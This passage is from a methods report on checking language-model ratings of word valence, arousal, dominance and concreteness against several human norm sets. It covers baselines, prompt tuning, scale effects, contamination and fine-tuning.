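Two measures of the same trait should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits that share a method. Valence passes this test, since its correlation of .814 between the two sets is higher than any correlation between valence and another trait within either set. Arousal passes comfortably. Dominance fails because its correlation between the sets is only .326, well below the correlation between dominance and valence within each set, which is .717 in the Warriner set and .463 in the NRC set (.488 over all 20,007 NRC words). The Warriner valence scores therefore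 predict the Warriner dominance scores much better than the NRC dominance scores do.

Campbell and Fiske expected many measures to fail this comparison, and thought failure was probably typical in research on individual differences. Failure would be less serious if noise were the cause. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a more recent extension of their framework, applies the same reasoning to latent correlations, which a statistical model estimates after separating the traits from the noise in individual indicators. Correction for attenuation is a much simpler way to do something similar. Dominance still fails after this correction, which raises the agreement on dominance to .38 but also raises the correlation between valence and dominance to .85 in the Warriner set and .48 in the NRC set (this report's calculation).

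The cells marked with a dash are needed to test a more basic requirement, that two dominance measures correlate more highly with each other than either does with the other set's valence scores. Mohammad's figures allow only a guess at whether they do. If Warriner's dominance scores were related to NRC valence only through Warriner's valence scores, the correlation would be .717 × .814, or .58. That is well above the .326 correlation between the two dominance measures, so dominance probably fails this requirement as well. Both sets are public, and filling in the missing cells would take a few minutes.

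Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement is that the traits relate to one another in the same way whichever method measures them. More arousing words tend to be rated less dominant in the Warriner set (a correlation of −.180) but more dominant in the NRC set (.322).

Warriner's and Mohammad's dominance ratings may differ because the raters answered different questions. Warriner's raters reported their own feelings, and they gave *earthquake* a dominance of 2.14 out of 9, one of the lowest scores in the set. Mohammad asked about association with being powerful or influential. An earthquake makes people feel powerless because it is so powerful, and the same could be true of many violent or frightening things. If so, both groups answered their question sensibly, and it is a mistake to call both answers "dominance".

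Comparisons with other norms support this. For about a thousand words, Warriner's dominance ratings correlate at .795 with those in ANEW, whose instructions they closely follow. They also correlate at .833 with Spanish ratings and .774 with Portuguese ratings. Part of the difference from .326 may come from the ANEW words, because many are strongly emotional and therefore easier to order. But Warriner's raters would be unlikely to agree so much more with Spanish speakers than with other English speakers if all of them had done the same task. A difference in the task is the likelier explanation, although these comparisons can't separate the effect of the question from that of the response format, because the NRC set changed both.

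A high correlation between a model and one set of dominance norms is therefore hard to interpret. Before choosing a norm set to check the model against, a researcher has to decide which of the questions put to human raters the model is meant to answer.

### Three human baselines

Papers often report that a model agrees with people as well as people agree with one another. This can mean at least three different things, and Muraki's ratings show how much those meanings differ.

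- One rater with another: .34.
- One rater with the average of a separate group: about .53. This is $\sqrt{.34 \times .84}$, calculated for this report by treating a single rater as a measure with a reliability of .34.
- One group's average with another group's average: .84 for two panels of the same size and kind, or .86 in the actual comparison with the 2014 norms.

GPT-4o's ratings correlate at .81 with the Muraki averages. This is well above both the correlation between two individual raters (.34) and the correlation between one rater and the group average (.53), but slightly below what a second panel's averages would achieve. Because the model is being compared with averages, .34 is never the right baseline. Which of the other two applies depends on the claim, since a model needs to do as well as a single person does against the group to replace one rater among many, and as well as another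 group's average to replace the norming study.

Conde and colleagues sensibly recommend comparing a model's correlation with human norms to the correlations between different human sets. They say that a model which matches these may be able to replace individual human judgments, but matching the correlation between two sets of averages is evidence for a much stronger claim, that the model can replace a whole panel. A model could fall well short of that correlation and still be better than most individual raters.

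When researchers compare each rater with the group average, they should leave that rater's own scores out of the average. Otherwise the rater's scores are partly correlated with themselves, which noticeably inflates the human baseline when there are only ten raters.

### How many raters is a model worth?

In *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2024), Trott turned the comparison with human groups into a number. The "number needed to beat" is how many people's ratings have to go into an average before it agrees with published norms better than the model does. Trott calculated it for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model than GPT-4o, on four kinds of judgment:

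- the concreteness and the valence of 871 senses of ambiguous words, such as *bow (ship)* and *bow (arrow)*, from the Glasgow norms;
- how closely related a word's meanings are in two sentences, as with *lamb* in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb";
- iconicity, or how much a word's form resembles its meaning, for 800 words.

GPT-4 rated one item at a time, with instructions that matched those of the original studies as closely as possible. Trott then recruited new raters in the United States, all native English speakers, and gave each one a list of 50 to 84 items. To make the comparison fair to the human raters, Trott excluded people who failed an attention check, where there was one, or whose ratings correlated below .1 with the published norms.

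For each list, Trott drew many groups of one, two, three or more raters, averaged each group's ratings and correlated the averages with the published norms. The number needed to beat is the group size at which these correlations become reliably higher than GPT-4's. The table below shows Spearman correlations averaged over lists. The last column gives this report's predictions, calculated from the single-rater results with the Spearman-Brown formula.

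| Judgment | One rater with the norms | GPT-4 with the norms | Number needed to beat GPT-4 | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | .78 | .80 | 2 | 2 |
| Concreteness | .67 | .80 | 3 | 3 |
| Iconicity | .37 | .60 | 5 or 8 | 5 |
| Valence | .55 | .75 | 11 | 4 |

GPT-4 did better than about 70% of individual raters on concreteness and about 80% on valence, but averages of quite small groups beat it on most tasks. For iconicity, the group needed 5 raters when Trott tested the ratio of the human correlation to GPT-4's, and 8 when Trott tested the difference. Trott concludes that the model reflects the judgment of more than one person, though not of a large crowd.

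The prediction works well except for valence, where it gives about four raters instead of the observed 11. The higher number probably reflects the sample more than GPT-4. After exclusions, 142 people remained for 17 valence lists, or just over eight per list, so only lists with at least 11 raters could supply groups of that size. The test for groups of 11 used 512 groups, and a single list could contribute up to 500, so a few lists must have determined the result. Trott notes that uneven numbers of raters and differences between lists affected the valence and iconicity results.

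The results also depend on the choice of correlation coefficient. With Pearson instead of Spearman, no group size that Trott tested beat GPT-4 on valence, but GPT-4 was no better than the average single rater on relatedness. Trott suggests it might make sense to use whichever coefficient gives the lower value, to avoid overrating the model.

The new raters also differed from the young Glasgow raters who produced the norms. Those who judged valence lived in the United States and were about 38 years old on average. If the two populations judge some words differently, the new averages will agree less well with the Glasgow norms than a fresh Glasgow sample would. This would inflate the estimate of how many human raters are needed to match GPT-4's agreement with the norms.

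The number needed to beat has an advantage over a correlation, because noise in the published norms lowers the model's correlation and the human groups' correlations alike. It is also easier to interpret. By this report's calculation from the Muraki reliabilities, GPT-4o's correlation of .81 for the concreteness of multi-word expressions is about what the average of seven raters would achieve. But the number depends heavily on how consistent people are. Against Warriner's averages, a model with a correlation of .70 on both scales would match the average of about two raters for valence and about 22 for arousal, because single raters are much worse at predicting the average for arousal.

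A model worth three raters still isn't interchangeable with three people, because people's individual quirks tend to cancel out as a group grows, whereas asking the same model again mostly repeats its mistakes. For example, when Trott averaged GPT-4's ratings equally with the human average, the result beat human ratings alone in groups smaller than six. In larger groups, equal averaging gave GPT-4 too much weight, and counting it as just one more rater worked better.

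## Collecting the model's ratings without tuning them to the test

Trying several prompts and keeping the one whose ratings correlate best with a norm set is a sensible way to get good ratings from a model, but it makes that correlation weaker evidence that the ratings are valid, because the correlation is partly a result of how the prompt was selected. A fair test requires keeping track of which human data influenced which choice.

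### Model and version

Up to 2025, Conde and colleagues got their best results from GPT-4o and its cheaper version, GPT-4o-mini. The more expensive GPT-4.5 did worse, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better rater. They recommend comparing candidates against human data and choosing an open model if its correlations are good enough, because other researchers can then rerun it exactly. Researchers who use a commercial model need to record its full version name, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18, because companies update and withdraw models. Martínez and colleagues found that the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o gave slightly different ratings, though the overall quality was the same.

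Comparing candidate models against human data is already a form of tuning, and a model may rank first because of the setup. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity, using twelve combinations of scale and prompt length. Five models came first in at least one combination for sentiment, and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 came first in four of the toxicity combinations and ninth in two others.

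### Wording and anchor examples

Martínez and colleagues first gave GPT-4o the instructions that Muraki's human raters had read, but at 363 words these were too long to repeat for every expression, so they used much shorter prompts. The arousal prompt has the same form as the valence prompt described earlier, with 1 for "very calm, relaxed" and 9 for "very aroused, energized". It gives *grain*, *dull* and *rest* as examples of a 1, and *gun*, *lover* and *thrill* as examples of a 9.

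The researchers used the Warriner ratings to choose the instructions that worked best for valence and arousal. They also adopted the Warriner scale, and some of their examples are words with extreme Warriner ratings, such as *grain* and *gun* for arousal and *pedophile* and *vacation* for valence. Because the Warriner set helped shape the procedure, it is a development set and no longer an independent test. The Glasgow and NRC sets are still fair tests of the prompts if nobody looked at them while choosing the wording.

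When prompts are tested against Warriner's norms, the main danger is that the winning prompt is the one that best brings out whatever is peculiar to Warriner's raters, question or scale. Luck is a smaller concern. With 13,914 words and a correlation around .75, the standard error is about .004 (this report's calculation), so trying a handful of prompts could hardly raise the result much by chance. Conde and colleagues suggest setting some words aside while testing prompts and using them only for the final check. This protects against luck, but the ratings for those words come from the same raters answering the same question, so a researcher needs a different norm set to find out whether a prompt has picked up their peculiarities.

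Small changes to the prompt can matter a lot. Conde and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini how familiar 2,545 English words are and compared its answers with two sets of human ratings, the Glasgow norms and the older MRC database. Leaving out the colon and quotation marks around the word lowered the Spearman correlation by .12. The best prompt for the two sets together included three example ratings, *imam* (2), *theology* (4) and *fridge* (7).

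The model's highest correlations were .79 with MRC and .82 with Glasgow, about the same as the correlation between the two human sets (.80). However, the researchers had used both sets to look for good prompts, while nobody had adjusted either human set to fit the other. They also describe a simpler approach for a well-studied property like this, which is to use the published human instructions unchanged. Researchers who do this without trying alternatives can't overfit the prompt to the human ratings.

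### One fresh query per word

Each word should go to the model in a new query, through an API rather than a chat window. This prevents earlier words from influencing a word's rating and makes the ratings easier to reproduce, but it differs from how people rate words. Warriner's raters could compare each word with the rest of a long list, and anchor examples in a prompt replace only part of that experience.

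To check whether earlier words influence later ratings, Conde and colleagues recommend running the list in two different orders and correlating the results. A correlation below .96 suggests that the ratings depend on word order or cover too narrow a range to be stable. A higher correlation shows only that the model gives nearly the same ratings both times, which it could do even if the ratings were bad.

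Models occasionally skip a word, which may match every later rating in an automated list to the wrong word. Asking the model to repeat each word with its rating makes these gaps visible, but sometimes makes the ratings worse. The direction of the scale also needs attention. For arousal, Kriegmair and Wulff kept the wording that Warriner's raters had seen, with 1 for excited and 9 for calm, then subtracted each answer from 10 so that higher numbers meant more arousal.

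### Temperature and the probability-weighted score

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses among them. At zero, it picks the most likely token. Even then, commercial models don't give exactly the same ratings every time, but Conde and colleagues usually found correlations above .96 between runs. At higher temperatures, averaging several runs is better.

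Temperature probably doesn't matter much. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* that Gemini's agreement with people on a 0-to-5 scale stayed between .78 and .82 at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1.

Picking the most likely number throws away information. Asked how concrete *shoot a film* is on a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave a probability of .646 to the rating 4, .346 to 3, .006 to 5 and .001 to 2. The most likely answer is 4, but the model came fairly close to answering 3. The probability-weighted score that Martínez and colleagues used takes this into account:

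$$s = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k} = \frac{4(.646)+3(.346)+5(.006)+2(.001)}{.999} = \frac{3.654}{.999} \approx 3.66$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$. Dividing by the total corrects for probability that went to other tokens or was lost in rounding. The probabilities describe the model's next token, and they don't guarantee that about 35% of people would rate *shoot a film* a 3.

For the concreteness of multi-word expressions, probability weighting raised GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with human ratings only from .798 to .812. In the familiarity study, it raised the correlation by up to .10 for GPT-4o-mini and about .30 for the small open model Llama 3.1-8B. The gain depends on how widely the model spreads probability across the possible ratings. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, found that Llama-3.3-70B put nearly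 all the probability on one number, so its weighted scores still clustered around a few values.

Licht and colleagues also cite evidence that letting a model reason step by step before answering can distort these probabilities. Some commercial interfaces don't return them, or return only the top few. For over 90% of texts, at least one rating from 1 to 9 was missing from GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, though this usually does little harm because the missing ratings have very low probabilities.

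### Ratings or best-worst choices?

People often judge more reliably when they choose between items than when they rate them. In *You are an expert annotator*, Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) tested whether this is true of GPT-3.5, using about 7,100 tweets that people had scored for joy, anger, fear or sadness with best-worst scaling. Averaged over the four emotions, the model's best-worst scores correlated at .78 with the human scores. With the best rating scale they tried, its ratings correlated at .62 when it was given one tweet at a time and .66 when it was given four.

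The comparison favored best-worst choices in two ways. The human scores also came from best-worst choices, and the model judged the same sets of four, so the chance make-up of each set affected both the human and model scores. Sharing the sets probably helped a little, since the correlation with new random sets was .76 even though there were 50% more of them.

Bagdon and colleagues then tested the model on 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100 for six emotions. When the model judged one emotion at a time, ratings did better on three emotions and best-worst choices did better on the other three. When it judged all six at once, as the human raters had, ratings did better on five. The researchers concluded that it matters how closely the model's procedure matches the original human one, though they still prefer best-worst choices for new data.

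GPT-3.5's ratings were also at a disadvantage because each was the model's single answer rather than an average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. Licht and colleagues compared such weighted ratings with choices between two texts, using five open-weight models and three collections of political texts. With five examples in the prompt, the ratings did as well as the choices or better, even though the human scores came from choices between pairs. For the negativity of campaign ads, Qwen-2.5-72B reached a Spearman correlation of .92 with ratings and .87 with choices. This casts doubt on the argument that a method will work better for models because it works better for human raters, though the study didn't test best-worst scaling with sets of four.

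Best-worst choices allow a direct comparison of single judgments. Haider, Perschl and Rehbein (2025), in *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling*, used an 1845 survey in which Bavarian foresters described how common various animals were. Agreement beyond chance averaged .43 between two people, .41 between a person and GPT-4, and .43 between a person and the open model DeepSeek-V3. The two models agreed more closely with each other (.56), so they may share some errors.

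The scores are coarse, however. Each text appeared in eight sets, and a model judged each set once, so a text could receive only 17 different scores. More sets would allow finer scores, but for the 13,915 Warriner words, even eight appearances each would take 27,830 queries, twice as many as rating every word once.

### What the scale changes

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, including summaries and chatbot answers, on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students' average scores and the models' average scores was .85 on the 0-to-5 scale, .81 on 0 to 10 and .84 on 0 to 100. This measure of agreement falls when one group gives higher numbers than the other, even if both rank the items alike. The students also agreed slightly less among themselves on the 0-to-10 scale, so the models may not be the only cause of the lower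 agreement there.

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts on 16 scales, which differed in the number of points and in whether they allowed decimals or negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and put about 20% of texts into a different category (low, middle or high). Sentiment scores were the most stable, and sentiment is the property most like valence. Only 8% to 10% of texts changed category for sentiment, compared with 29% to 40% for toxicity.

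Scales with negative numbers were a particular problem for toxicity ratings, apparently because models treated 0 as "not toxic" rather than as the midpoint. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found the same pattern on a scale from −3 to 3. In their study, changing the scale alone moved a model's average toxicity score by up to .93 points on a 1-to-7 scale, while the typical change for sentiment was .06. Arousal ratings could have a similar problem, since a model might treat 0 as "not arousing" rather than as halfway between calm and excited.

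These shifts matter most when the model's numbers need to match human ones. Some of the shift that Jo and colleagues measured comes from rounding, because a three-point scale without decimals doesn't allow values in between. But they found that agreement with human labels also varied with the scale, so the main comparison is worth repeating on at least one other scale, as they recommend.

### Whether to match each human set's format

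Suppose a researcher asks a model for 1-to-9 ratings to compare with the Warriner set and for best-worst choices to compare with the NRC set. The model's format then matches the human format in each comparison, but the two human sets still differ in format, which may lower their correlation with each other. The model could therefore seem to agree with people better than people agree among themselves, simply because the researcher changed its format to match each set.

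For that reason, the main test should compare one set of model ratings, from one prompt and one scale, with every human set. A second run that matches a human set's format can help explain a low correlation. If agreement with NRC arousal rises when the model makes best-worst choices, the format probably accounts for some of the gap. The researcher can test the effect of the question in the same way, by asking what people associate with a word instead of how it makes someone feel.

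Collecting human and model ratings in different formats also limits what a comparison can show. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) converted people's best-worst scores for the intensity of praise to a 1-to-7 scale and compared them with model ratings. The converted scores are still relative, so the comparison can't show whether a model rates praise as too intense in general.

### Contamination

The Warriner, Glasgow and NRC sets are all public, so their scores may be in a model's training data. A model that has learned the published score for *happiness* can rate *happiness* well even if it rates new words badly. Checking it against several public sets doesn't remove this problem, because it may have learned all of them. If a model had learned both the Warriner and the NRC arousal scores and returned their average, it would correlate at about .90 with each set (this report's calculation, from $\sqrt{(1+.615)/2}$).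 That is far above the correlation of .615 between the two sets, so the model might look like an exceptionally good rater.

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) provides evidence that models learn psychological tests. The 21 models it tested could recall items and scoring rules from four common questionnaires, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. This makes contamination by word norms plausible but doesn't show that it happens, because averages for 14,000 words are much harder to memorize than a questionnaire.

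Collecting new human ratings is the best remedy, but the items should be new too. If a model has learned the Warriner score for *jail*, that score will also predict how a new group of people rate the word. To avoid this, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the model Grok 4.1 write new sentences, then recruited 10 people to rate each one for sentiment or 15 for toxicity. They took their prompt examples from sentences that they left out of the test. However, machine-written sentences may be unusually easy for models to judge, and new words or phrases tend to be rarer than those in existing norms. A drop in correlation on new items could therefore mean that the new items are harder, not that the model had memorized the old ones.

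For new ratings, Conde and colleagues suggest starting with 12 raters and adding more if reliability is below .8. Their worked example contains an arithmetic mistake. If 12 raters give a reliability of .6, the Spearman-Brown formula requires 32 raters to reach .8, not about 19.

Another remedy is to search the training data, which is possible only for fully open models such as OLMo 2. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports such a search for texts from reading experiments, done mainly by matching sequences of tokens. This method misses small changes in form, so it could easily miss a norm table that someone had sorted differently or rescaled from 1–9 to 0–1. Finding no norms in an open model's training data also doesn't show whether GPT-4o was trained on them.

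For closed models, researchers can use norms published after the model's stated training cutoff, but they can't verify that date. They can also test whether a particular text was in the training data, though Conde and colleagues warn that these tests can miss texts that were.

### Chatbots among the human raters

The opposite risk with new ratings is that online workers let a chatbot answer for them. The human data would then contain machine ratings, and the model's ratings would appear to match people's when they partly matched another model's. The Warriner and 2018 NRC ratings don't have this problem because people gave them before ChatGPT existed.

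Conde and colleagues propose checking that no participant's ratings correlate more highly with a popular chatbot's ratings than with the other participants'. The comparison has to use the other participants' average, and even then many honest raters would fail the check by chance. In Muraki's concreteness data, an honest rater should correlate at about .53 with the average of the others and, if GPT-4o's errors are unrelated to that person's quirks, at about .52 with GPT-4o (this report's estimate). It makes more sense to look for people whose correlation with the chatbot is far above everyone else's, since someone who copies its answers should have a correlation close to 1.

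Removing people too readily would also bias the test. It would first exclude those who happen to agree with the chatbot, which would make the model's correlation with the remaining raters too low.

### Fine-tuning on human norms

Instead of adjusting the prompt, researchers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on words paired with their human ratings. Conde and colleagues did this for familiarity, training on 1,500 of their 2,545 words and testing on the other 1,045. They made three versions of GPT-4o-mini, and the table shows how much each improved on the test words.

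| Ratings used for fine-tuning | Gain in Spearman correlation with Glasgow | Gain in Spearman correlation with MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | .10 | .04 |
| MRC | .03 | .09 |
| Average of the two | .09 | .08 |

None of the test words appeared in training, so the gains all extend to new words. But most of the improvement on one human set disappeared when the researchers tested the model on the other set. The model had evidently learned more about how one group of people used one scale than about familiarity in general. The same thing can happen with arousal, where a model fine-tuned on Warriner's ratings matches those much better than other human sets.

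The version trained on the average agreed with each human set better than the sets agreed with each other. This is useful to anyone who wants a compromise between the two sets, but neither can then serve as an independent test. An independent test would require a third set, with words that were not in the training data.

For ratings, Conde and colleagues recommend at least 3,000 words, with about 60% for training and 40% for testing, and keeping one sample untouched until the end. Trying dozens of fine-tuned models on the same test words and reporting the best one would make those words development data too. Comparisons need extra care because each involves several items. Licht and colleagues set aside 100 texts and excluded from training every pair containing any of them, since otherwise the model would have learned something about the test texts.

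Fine-tuning also passes on the limits of the human data. One team trained a model on Spanish ratings of the age at which people learn words. The raters had put everything learned after age 11 into a single category, so the model gave an age of 10 or 11 to all words that people learn late. Test words from the same norms would not have revealed the problem, because their human ratings stopped at the same point.

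## Comparing one model with three human sets: GPT-4o on valence and arousal

Martínez and colleagues wanted valence and arousal ratings for multi-word expressions, but no large human set existed to check them against. So in the second of their five studies, they first had GPT-4o rate single words, which they could check against the Warriner, Glasgow and NRC sets. On valence, GPT-4o agrees with all three about as well as they agree with one another. On arousal, it correlates at .81 with one set and .56 with another, and the human sets also disagree with one another, so its ratings are much harder to judge.

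### The prompts and the shared words

The study used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, the valence and arousal prompts introduced above, and the probability-weighted scores described earlier. The valence prompt gives *pedophile*, *AIDS* and *wreck* as examples of a 1 and *vacation*, *fantastic* and *laugh* as examples of a 9. As printed, both prompts use the term "multi-word expression" for the item, although here it was a single word. Reversing the scale to run from 9 to 1 lowered the correlations by .01 to .02, and averaging the two directions didn't help.

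GPT-4o's task most resembles the one Warriner's raters had. Both tasks used the same scale and were about feelings, whereas the NRC raters judged associations and the Glasgow raters judged what the word stands for. The researchers had also used the Warriner ratings to choose the prompt. If these factors decided the outcome, GPT-4o would match the Warriner set best.

The comparison covers 13,914 Warriner words, of which 4,083 are also in the Glasgow set and 13,864 in the NRC set. The table gives the correlations for the human sets and GPT-4o.

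| | Valence, Pearson | Valence, Spearman | Arousal, Pearson | Arousal, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warriner and Glasgow | .92 | .91 | .61 | .60 |
| Warriner and NRC | .86 | .84 | .68 | .66 |
| Glasgow and NRC | .90 | .88 | .54 | .53 |
| GPT-4o and Warriner | .90 | .88 | .74 | .73 |
| GPT-4o and Glasgow | .93 | .92 | .56 | .57 |
| GPT-4o and NRC | .87 | .86 | .81 | .79 |

### Valence: GPT-4o fits in with the human sets

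The table shows how well GPT-4o and the other two human sets predict each human set's valence ratings. The Glasgow ratings correlate at .93 with GPT-4o, .92 with Warriner and .90 with NRC, so GPT-4o comes first by .01. For the Warriner ratings, Glasgow comes first (.92), then GPT-4o (.90), then NRC (.86). For the NRC scores, the order is Glasgow (.90), GPT-4o (.87), Warriner (.86).

A reader couldn't tell from these correlations which of the four lists came from GPT-4o. This is good evidence of validity because the human sets used different questions and raters and, for NRC, a different response format. If GPT-4o had only picked up the peculiarities of one set, it would be unlikely to match all three this well.

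Differences of .02 or .03 shouldn't count for much, though. Each correlation seems to use only the words that the pair shares, so GPT-4o's .90 with Warriner covers nearly 14,000 words, while the Glasgow set's .92 covers only about 4,000. The Glasgow words may be easier to rank.

### Arousal: the human sets disagree first

The human sets correlate with each other at only .54 to .68 on arousal. Differences in response format can't fully explain this. Warriner and Glasgow both use a nine-point scale, but they correlate less (.61) than Warriner and NRC (.68), whose scores come from different formats, with NRC using best-worst choices.

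Two correlations on nearly the same words suggest that the instructions matter more than the response format for arousal ratings. Hollis and Westbury changed the format but kept close to Warriner's instructions, and their arousal scores for the ANEW words correlated at .77 with Warriner's. In the Glasgow study, Scott and colleagues kept ANEW's nine-point scale but wrote their own instructions, and they report an arousal correlation of .66 with ANEW for 951 words. For valence, the corresponding correlations are .96 and .95. The comparison is rough because the raters differ and one correlation is with Warriner and the other with ANEW.

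GPT-4o predicts the Warriner arousal ratings better (.74) than either of the other human sets does. It predicts the NRC scores much better than the Warriner ratings do (.81 against .68), but the Glasgow ratings worse (.56 against .61). The NRC result supports Martínez and colleagues' statement that GPT-4o does well on arousal, particularly for the Glasgow and NRC sets. However, two older models trained on Warriner's ratings correlate slightly better with the Glasgow set than GPT-4o does.

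A researcher who checked GPT-4o only against NRC would conclude that it rates arousal well, but would have serious doubts after checking it only against Glasgow instead.

### Fitting one common factor

A simple model helps to show whether GPT-4o's three correlations fit together. Suppose that each human set measures one shared factor, which we could call arousal, plus other things that are unrelated from one set to the next. Let $\lambda$ be a set's correlation with that factor. The correlation between two sets is then the product of their two $\lambda$ values:

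$$r_{WG}=\lambda_W\lambda_G, \qquad r_{WN}=\lambda_W\lambda_N, \qquad r_{GN}=\lambda_G\lambda_N$$

Here $W$, $G$ and $N$ stand for Warriner, Glasgow and NRC. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves only $\lambda_W$:

$$\lambda_W=\sqrt{\frac{r_{WG}\,r_{WN}}{r_{GN}}}=\sqrt{\frac{.61\times .68}{.54}}=.88$$

GPT-4o's correlation with a set should likewise equal its correlation with the factor multiplied by the set's $\lambda$. Its correlation of .74 with Warriner implies a correlation of .74/.88 = .84 with the factor. The other two sets each give another estimate of this correlation, so all three estimates should agree. The table shows the results, which were calculated for this report.

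| | Warriner | Glasgow | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence: the set's correlation with the factor | .94 | .98 | .92 |
| Valence: implied correlation of GPT-4o with the factor | .96 | .95 | .95 |
| Arousal: the set's correlation with the factor | .88 | .70 | .78 |
| Arousal: implied correlation of GPT-4o with the factor | .84 | .80 | 1.04 |

For valence, GPT-4o correlates at about .95 with what the three human sets have in common, and the estimate is almost the same whichever set we use to calculate it.

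For arousal, the NRC set implies a correlation of 1.04, which is impossible. Rounding doesn't explain this, since even the most favorable unrounded values would give 1.02. Spearman correlations give 1.03. Based on GPT-4o's agreement with the other two sets, its correlation with NRC should be .62 to .66, but it is .81. The natural explanation is that GPT-4o shares something with the NRC set that the human sets don't all share.

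The model assumes, among other things, that all the correlations describe the same words, which they don't. Warriner and NRC might correlate above .68 on the 4,000 or so Glasgow words. If they correlated at .74 there and nothing else changed, the impossible estimate of 1.04 would fall to 1.00. But the three estimates would still be .81, .84 and 1.00, and GPT-4o's correlation with NRC would probably also rise on those words.

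The other important assumption is that the sets share nothing except the factor. We can test this by splitting the four lists into two pairs and multiplying the correlations within each pair. If the assumption holds, the result is the product of all four $\lambda$ values, so it should be the same however we pair the lists.

| Pairing | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Warriner–Glasgow × GPT-4o–NRC | .80 | .49 |
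| Warriner–NRC × GPT-4o–Glasgow | .80 | .38 |
| GPT-4o–Warriner × Glasgow–NRC | .81 | .40 |

The valence products are practically equal. For arousal, the first product is too high, possibly because GPT-4o and NRC agree too well or because Warriner and Glasgow do. If Warriner and Glasgow correlated at about .48 instead of .61, the model would fit almost as well as it does for valence. They share a rating scale, so some extra agreement between them is plausible. We can't tell from the correlations alone which pair agrees too well, and it may be both.

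### Noise explains the high correlations but not the uneven ones

GPT-4o's ratings have almost no random noise, while the human averages have some. A model can therefore agree with a human set better than another human set does without being a better judge of arousal. But this difference in noise can't explain the 1.04. Noise in a human set lowers all of that set's correlations in the same proportion, including its correlation with the factor, so it cancels out of the calculation. Low noise in GPT-4o's ratings raises all three of its correlations together.

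Correcting for noise changes which set GPT-4o seems closest to. Given the reliabilities discussed earlier, even a perfect rater would correlate only about .83 with the Warriner arousal ratings and .97 with the NRC scores. Dividing GPT-4o's raw correlations by these ceilings gives .89 for Warriner and .83 for NRC (this report's calculation). So the model probably matches the Warriner set best, as expected from its prompt, and the raw correlations don't show this because Warriner's arousal ratings are noisy. If the published Warriner reliability describes only half the data, which seems unlikely, the two corrected correlations would be about equal.

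In the Glasgow set, 55 words received two separate sets of ratings because of how the word lists were made. Scott and colleagues report that correlations between the two sets ranged from .88 for dominance to .97 for valence across the nine properties, with arousal in between. Fifty-five words aren't many, but if they are typical, GPT-4o's corrected correlation with Glasgow arousal is still only .57 to .60. More Glasgow raters would hardly help, because those raters seem to have judged something partly different.

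### Do pleasant things count as arousing?

The correlation between valence and arousal within each set is a clue to what the raters judged. In the Warriner set it is −.185, so unpleasant words tend to be rated slightly more arousing. In the NRC set it is −.287 for the same words. In the Glasgow set it is +.35, so pleasant words tend to be rated more arousing, perhaps because the raters understood arousal as excitement, which is usually positive in everyday English. The Glasgow raters also rated every word on both properties, so their judgments of one may have influenced their judgments of the other.

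If this is the main source of the disagreement, the sets should agree better once we remove the part of arousal that valence predicts. The partial correlation does this:

$$r_{12\cdot V}=\frac{r_{12}-r_{1V}\,r_{2V}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1V}^2)(1-r_{2V}^2)}}$$

The correlation rises from .61 to .73 between Warriner and Glasgow and from .54 to .71 between Glasgow and NRC, but it hardly changes between Warriner and NRC, from .68 to .67 (all calculated for this report). Glasgow no longer correlates less with the other two sets than they do with each other.

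These numbers are approximate. The calculation treats the three valence columns as interchangeable, which is reasonable given how well they agree. It also combines correlations from different word lists, and the Glasgow figure of +.35 is a rank correlation. The formula removes only the linear part of the relationship between valence and arousal, which is curved because very pleasant and very unpleasant words are both more arousing than neutral ones.

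GPT-4o's arousal ratings, like NRC's, seem to lean toward negative things. The ten multi-word expressions it rated most arousing all concern violence, terrorism or sexual abuse, such as *suicide bomber* and *terrorist attack*. The most arousing NRC words are *abduction*, *exorcism* and *homicide*, whereas the most arousing words in the Warriner set include *sex* as well as *gun* and *insanity*. GPT-4o also rated *best friend* and *summer vacation* about as pleasant as the scale allows, but below 4 for arousal. Someone who takes arousal to mean excitement might well rate a summer vacation higher. But GPT-4o gave very high arousal ratings to *Latin lover* and *love affair*, so it isn't simply rating how bad things are.

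Martínez and colleagues don't report a correlation between GPT-4o's valence and arousal ratings for these words. If it is −.3, close to the NRC figure, removing valence would give GPT-4o correlations of .73 with Warriner, .74 with Glasgow and .79 with NRC. Refitting the common factor would then give estimates of .88, .84 and .98 (this report's calculation). These still don't quite agree, but none is impossible, and the poor match with Glasgow disappears.

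This is the most promising explanation of the pattern, though the −.3 is only a guess. It is easy to check because the researchers have published GPT-4o's ratings. Those ratings come from the August 2024 version of the model, so the results may differ slightly from those in the study.

### Format, raters and prompt selection

The NRC's best-worst format could still partly explain the result. Hollis and Westbury's best-worst arousal scores matched an older text-based model more closely than scale ratings did, so models trained on text may have something in common with best-worst scores. But GPT-4o gave scale ratings, so a shared format would, if anything, bring it closer to Warriner and Glasgow, which also used scales.

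Differences between the raters are a weak explanation on their own. The young, mostly female Glasgow raters judged valence and arousal in the same sessions, and their valence ratings agree extremely well with everyone else's. A difference between populations would therefore have to affect arousal while barely affecting valence. That is possible, but the instructions are a simpler explanation.

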